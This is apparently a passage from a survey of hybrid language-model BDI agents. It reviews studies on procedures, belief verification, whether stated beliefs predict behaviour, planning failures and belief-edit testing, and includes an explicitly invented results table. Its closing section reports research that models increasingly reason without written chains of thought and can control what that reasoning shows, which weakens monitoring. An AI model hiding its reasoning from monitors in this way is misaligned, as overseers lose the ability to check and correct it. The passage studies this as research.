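Who writes the procedures seems to matter. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of task. Curated skills raised success rates by 16.6 percentage points on average. *SoK* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that models using skills they had written themselves scored 1.3 points lower on average than with no skills. NatBDI's large gains also came from plans that people had prepared.

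Detailed stored procedures help an agent more than abstract advice when they fit the task, but they do more harm when they don't. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent called Hermes that stores detailed procedures from earlier tasks. In ScienceWorld, Hermes retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal. It followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task.

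The Utah agent's plan for the Moon question has abstract conditions, so the agent can easily select it for other questions, but its steps are so detailed that they are wrong for most of them.

### Checks that could catch a wrong value

Lawton and colleagues plan to add a permanent store that keeps old versions of beliefs, records where each belief came from and resolves conflicts. The agent's current beliefs have a `source` field, but it contains only broad labels such as `web_search`, so Kipchoge's pace and the speed of light would have the same label. If the store also recorded the search query, a person could notice the mistake immediately, and a language model could check whether the source supports the value.

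*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) provides some evidence for this approach. Its agent records the reasons for each stored conclusion, so it can identify which conclusions to recheck when circumstances change. In the main experiment, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. The method depends on the agent recording the reasons.

The Utah researchers also propose rules that check for consistency before the agent commits to an intention. These would come too early to catch the speed of light, which entered the belief store after the intention was already in place. Even a later check would need more than the agent's own beliefs, because none of them contradicted the wrong value. It would need a rule such as this one, invented here:

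```
plausible_running_speed :- belief(denominator, Speed, kmh), Speed > 0, Speed < 45.
```

The agent's second verification method could run this rule, because it is written in Prolog. A rule that only checked the division would have accepted the answer, since the agent divided correctly. The speed limit would have caught the error, but it applies only to questions about runners, so it doesn't fit easily into a plan meant for any kind of ratio.

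The agent rarely uses Prolog, because its prompts ask for postconditions that the first method can handle and the model usually complies. When the agent does use Prolog, the model often writes code that the interpreter can't evaluate, with faulty arithmetic expressions or undefined terms. Lawton and colleagues want to improve the prompt and let the model correct its code. They would also have to stop steering the model so strongly towards the easier first method.

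A language model can also check the reasoning directly. Zhang and colleagues use one to rebuild the argument behind an answer step by step, starting from the original question. The model then checks each inference separately, without the rest of the agent's history. When they added this check to a GPT-4o agent, its average GAIA score rose from 57% to 62%. Such a check could flag the use of the speed of light even if the plan had asked for it, because nothing in the question supports using it.

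In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent finish only when evidence from its tools supports its answer. A separate model rebuilds a summary of that evidence after every action and leaves out the agent's unverified reasoning. On GAIA, this design scored 6.5 percentage points higher than ReAct when both used Qwen3-Coder-480B as the main model, but only 1.0 point higher when both used Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that could have been due to chance.

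The checker also made mistakes. Another model reviewed a sample of the GAIA runs from the best set-up with Claude Opus 4.5 and judged that the checker had validated the final answer poorly in 16% of them. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a correct answer was well supported. Vohra and colleagues examined attempts where ReAct succeeded but their own agent ultimately failed after the checker rejected an answer. With Claude Opus 4.5 on GAIA, only 20% of those ReAct successes rested on adequate evidence.

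## Testing whether declared beliefs and plans predict behaviour

An agent can give a correct answer without adequate evidence for it, so its success rate doesn't show whether it acted on the beliefs in its store. Testing that requires comparing those beliefs with what the agent does, preferably after changing one of them. The papers on NatBDI, ChatBDI, the Delft agent and the Utah agent report no such experiment. Ling and colleagues came closest when they raised the initial trust of some of the simulated people in SocaSim, but that system has no BDI interpreter.

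Three studies from 2026 provide more direct evidence about beliefs and plans. All three tested language models without a BDI interpreter, so their results are most relevant to hybrids in which the model makes the choices.

### Two standards for calling a state a belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and suitable desires. How the system works inside doesn't matter as long as the predictions succeed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from a recent version of this view, called interpretationism, without committing to it as a theory of what belief is.

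Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They consider an internal representation more belief-like the better it meets four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** it mostly separates true sentences from false ones on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, works for combinations of sentences, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
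- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** it guides what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model can't receive the winnings, and in 2024 most models did little except write text. However, researchers who have a model's weights can read and alter every internal value, which nobody can do with a person.

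They also argue that accuracy alone is too weak a test. In earlier work, they examined probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether the model represents a sentence as true. The probes did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but when they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found a feature that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

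These requirements were meant for representations inside a neural network, but we can also apply them to a belief base. A hybrid's stated beliefs may predict its behaviour and still fail one of the requirements. Suppose a language model chooses a delivery robot's actions from descriptions of what its camera sees, and a separate model call turns the same descriptions into a list of beliefs to show on a screen. The list would be accurate and would predict the robot's actions well. But the model that chooses the actions never receives the list, so the list fails the requirement of use.

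The grid robot that moves back and forth between two cells has the opposite problem. Its belief `free(east)` is accurate, and the interpreter uses it to choose a direction. But someone who assumed the robot was rational and wanted to get home would wrongly expect it to explore. A follower of Dennett might conclude that the robot doesn't really have the goal `reach(home)`, even though that goal is on its intention stack.

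### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could account for a model's answers to many different prompts. They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, each model answered three prompts about how likely the event was and 13 that required a decision.

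Many of the decisions were the same problem worded differently. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Someone who maximises expected value should act in all three situations when the probability is above one third.

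Let z be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and let aⱼ = 1 mean that it acts in decision j. Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The condition on βⱼ means that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without some restriction like this, the test would be empty, because a single real number can encode any pattern of behaviour. The formula also shows how strong the belief must be before the model is more likely to act than not. That happens when logit(z) is above −αⱼ/βⱼ, and one can compare this threshold with the one in the prompt.

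After fitting the formula, they took new cases, inferred z from the model's three probability answers and predicted its 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of the single number z did not detectably improve the predictions.

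The best models could also state the belief fairly well. The single probability they gave when asked directly achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all their other answers combined. Some weaker models needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in an equivalent problem worded differently. The strongest model showed little of this inconsistency.

This is encouraging for a hybrid that asks a strong model for a probability and stores the answer as a belief. However, Smolin and Wilder did not change a belief to see whether the decisions followed. A model's stated probability and its decision about a kidney test could both come from the patient's record without one affecting the other. The experiments also cover only one-off decisions with two options, so they provide little evidence about intentions, which an agent is supposed to keep over time.

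In another of their experiments, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five different lines of reasoning about the same case, then gave a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning came before. This matters for hybrids that make several model calls, such as the Utah agent, which uses separate calls to write its beliefs, make a plan and carry out the steps. If the reasoning from one call doesn't reach the next, the model may in effect base its choice on a different belief from the stored one. Passing the stored belief to the next call can prevent this, but only if the model uses it.

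Models don't always use what they can infer. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied requests based on a user's mistaken belief. In one example, a user sees a Python error, assumes that a package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment. Models usually gave better solutions when the prompt told them to infer the user's belief and use it than when it only asked for help. The average gain was 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly 12 for Qwen3.8-27B. The study covered beliefs about the user and had no BDI interpreter, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume a model will use a belief just because it can state it.

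### Competing beliefs inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues looked for beliefs in the internal activations of three open models. They told the models something false, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked them a question about it. In this example, "Paris" and "New York" competed as possible answers while the model reasoned.

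To measure the strength of each candidate, the researchers took an internal representation from the reasoning and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in that representation. They define belief dominance as

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b),

where g is the generated reasoning, L the number of layers, and hᵢˡ the representation at position i in layer l. The score ψ is 1 if belief b appears in the decoded text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the score for New York from the score for Paris shows which is stronger.

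For Gemma 3 27B, the median difference across such questions was 0.45 in favour of the true answer when the prompt contained only the question. It fell to −0.35, favouring the false answer, when the prompt also contained a false statement. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.61 to 0.21, so the true answer remained stronger. The false statement had a larger effect when it was attributed to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post.

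Unlike Smolin and Wilder, the researchers then intervened by adding the representation of the answer the model had not chosen back into its activations while it reasoned. This moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% expected by chance. These percentages count any shift in preference, however small, so they don't show how often the model changed its answer. The intervention did flip some final answers, even when the written reasoning stayed the same.

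This is fairly strong evidence for Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, but it is less informative about the other three requirements. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true. The representation of New York counts as a belief under this definition, although the model may "know" that the answer is Paris. The prompts also had weaker effects in a second task, working out what a pronoun referred to.

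A hybrid creates the same kind of competition when its belief store contradicts what the model learned in training. Even with a prompt to treat the user's statement as absolutely authoritative, Llama often kept to its own answer. It adopted the user's false answer in 39% of the cases where the two candidate answers competed least and 53% of those where they competed most. Putting a sentence in a prompt under the heading "beliefs" therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it, although there would be less competition for a belief about whether a particular door is locked, since the model has no prior knowledge of that door.

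The researchers also tested whether models could report the strength of their own beliefs. After seeing labelled examples, Gemma and Llama classified their beliefs as weak, medium or strong with 42% to 54% accuracy, where guessing would score 33%. When the researchers strengthened the false belief inside Gemma without changing the text of the question, it classified that belief as strong 47% of the time, up from 17%. The models therefore seem to have some access to their internal states, but a display of belief strength based on these reports would often be wrong.

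### Plans checked against hidden rules

Researchers often credit language-model agents with planning, monitoring their progress and correcting mistakes, usually because the agents complete tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* instead checked every action against a formal model that the agents couldn't see. The 50 tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds, and ten were impossible.

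In one setting, the language model received a full description of the task and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step and could ask about the current state at any time, but an action that broke the rules ended the attempt. GPT-4o did best in both settings, solving 31 of the 40 possible tasks when it wrote the plan in advance and 16 when it acted step by step.

That drop is surprising, because an agent in the step-by-step setting could have requested the whole task description, written a plan and carried it out. The researchers proved that this approach would do at least as well as planning in advance if the agent had enough calls, and every successful plan they observed fitted within the call limit. The drop therefore resulted from how the agents worked rather than from the setting.

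The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. In two thirds of attempts at possible tasks, they tried an action whose preconditions weren't met. Adding a second model call to criticise each proposed action didn't help, because the critic saw the same history and couldn't check the state either. When tasks were impossible, the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts.

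A BDI interpreter would address part of this problem, because it updates its beliefs in every cycle, even if the model doesn't request new information. The researchers recommend adding a validator that blocks disallowed actions, but they didn't test whether agents would then recover and finish the task.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of each. They excluded models trained for long reasoning, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The method is more useful for hybrids than the success rates are. One could give a hybrid the same tasks and check whether each step in its intention is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal. The researchers did not compare the agents' written reasoning with their actions, so we can't tell from the study whether the agents did what they said they intended.

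### Checking consistency with an ontology

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard vocabulary for recording an agent's mental states. An ontology defines types of things and the relations between them, so that a program can draw conclusions from a record and detect certain contradictions. This one has 22 types and 71 relations. In it, a belief can motivate a desire, a desire can lead to an intention, and an intention can specify a plan. Each can also have a justification and a period of validity.

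The ontology also prevents anything from being both a belief and a desire, and allows a process of belief formation to affect only beliefs. Suppose a log records that such a process generated "I want to pay Ghadeh", and labels the result as a desire. A reasoner would infer from the second rule that the result was a belief, and would report an inconsistency because it can't be both.

An ontology reasoner would miss other contradictions, because the content of a belief in the published examples is mostly an English comment, which the reasoner ignores. If one belief had the comment "the door is locked" and another "the door is open", the reasoner would detect no conflict unless someone also expressed these contents in a formal vocabulary. The ontology also has no rule against conflicting intentions. Zuppiroli and colleagues omitted such a rule on purpose, so that agents could hold incompatible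 intentions before committing to one. That fits poorly with Bratman's account, in which an intention is already a commitment.

Zuppiroli and colleagues also tested whether including the ontology in a prompt helped GPT-4o find contradictions. It made a difference in two of nine tests. In one, the model flagged buying water filters while at work as a contradiction only when it had the ontology. This doesn't seem like an improvement, since people can order water filters online at work. They describe the experiment as a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it doesn't separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's design.

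In another test, GPT-4o used the vocabulary to describe how a payment request led to a belief, a desire and finally an intention to pay. The model wrote this account from a description of the situation. No agent used these beliefs to decide on a payment, although the account reads like a full explanation of why an agent acted. One line also lists the intention as a trigger of the process that produced it.

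A record like this could be consistent and still have no connection with the agent's behaviour. But SEMAS, a rule-based platform, turns such records into beliefs for a running agent. Those beliefs do affect what the agent does, because a SEMAS rule fires when its triggering belief is present and its other conditions hold. The connection comes from the rules, and the ontology would be just as consistent without them.

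### Changing one belief at a time

We can test directly whether a hybrid uses its stored beliefs by editing one and seeing whether its behaviour changes as it should. For example, a doorkeeper might store its beliefs as English sentences, which a language model reads before choosing between unlocking the door and calling the porter. Its designers want it to follow P2 and P3 from the original door agent, so when the door is locked, it should unlock it if its stored beliefs include having the key, and otherwise call the porter.

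A tester first records what the agent does with its original beliefs, then replaces one of them, such as a belief about a key, with one that requires a different action. Everything else stays the same, including the conversation, the other beliefs, the plans and the model's settings. The tester next restores the original belief in different words, and finally deletes it. Each version needs many runs because a language model may produce different actions from the same input.

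The table shows invented results for four agents. Each figure is the number of runs out of 100 in which the agent unlocks the door.

| Belief about the key | Correct action | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "You have the key" | Unlock | 97 | 96 | 95 | 97 |
| Changed: "The porter has the key" | Call the porter | 3 | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| Paraphrased: "The key is in your possession" | Unlock | 96 | 96 | 38 | 95 |
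| Deleted | Call the porter | 4 | 94 | 5 | 88 |

Agent A acts on the belief and understands it in different words. Its belief about the key has behavioural grounding.

Agent B unlocks the door whatever its store contains. The belief might as well be decoration, and its choice must come from somewhere else.

Agent C responds to the original sentence but often fails to recognise the paraphrase, so it does not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement. In NatBDI, this pattern would suggest that the entailment classifier is at fault, because the rest of plan selection follows fixed rules.

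Agent D is the easiest to misjudge. It acts on a belief that someone else has the key, so a test that only changes the belief's content would make it look as reliable as Agent A. But when the belief is missing, it usually assumes that it has the key, so deleting the belief would probably not stop it from unlocking the door.

The tester could then find out where Agent D's assumption comes from. Suppose the conversation includes an earlier message about the porter handing over the key. If removing that message reduces the number of unlockings from 88 to 9, the assumption came mostly from the message. If the number stays near 88, the assumption more likely comes from what the model learned about doorkeepers in training. Describing the agent as a cleaning robot instead of a doorkeeper would help test this explanation.

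In everyday use, the doorkeeper would normally have its key and the belief would be true, so its logs would mostly resemble the first row, where all four agents do the right thing at least 95% of the time. The stored belief would predict their behaviour almost perfectly, and nobody could tell from the logs that Agent B ignores it.

A good test would also include an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the door's colour from green to blue. If that changed the agent's choice, the agent might be reacting to any change in the prompt. Small differences could easily be due to chance, such as 60 unlockings in 100 runs of one version and 50 in 100 runs of another.

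Changing one belief and keeping everything else the same can also make the agent's information contradictory. If the conversation still includes a message that the doorkeeper received the key, a model might reasonably act on that message over an edited belief that the porter has it. The tester should therefore try the edit both with and without the message. If the agent doesn't act on the edited belief only when the message is present, that would show that the message can override the belief store, which the designers may or may not have intended.

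The same method works for intentions. A tester could change a delivery robot's destination halfway through a trip and see whether the robot keeps pursuing the old goal, as two of Menon and colleagues' models did. This failure would not appear in a log of normal deliveries.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

The deletion test is harder to interpret when the model can infer the deleted belief from others in the store. Suppose the store still contains "the key was on the hook this morning" and "you emptied the hook at nine". If the model writes "I took the key from the hook, so I can unlock the door", the tester can see the inference and delete those two beliefs as well. If the model makes the same inference without writing it down, the tester sees only that the agent unlocks the door.

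According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models are getting better at reasoning without a written chain of thought, and this improvement tracks progress in pretraining. The measure of progress is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this measure to compare progress and set shared safety standards.

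*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to work without written reasoning. The OpenAI researchers also found that some architectural changes improve this ability, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

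These findings concern written reasoning, but a belief base can lose its value in a similar way. An older model might have needed to write down intermediate conclusions to solve a problem, and a hybrid could store those conclusions as beliefs. A newer model may choose an action from the observations without them. It could still fill in the beliefs when the program prompts it, and they could all be true, but the hybrid might now behave like Agent B.

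Rules in the interpreter can limit the problem. If the doorkeeper may execute `unlock(door)` only when `has(key)` is in its belief base, the model can still infer that it has the key without declaring it, but the agent can't unlock the door until that belief is added to the base. There, a person can see it and a program can check its source. However, this protects only the actions that have such a condition.
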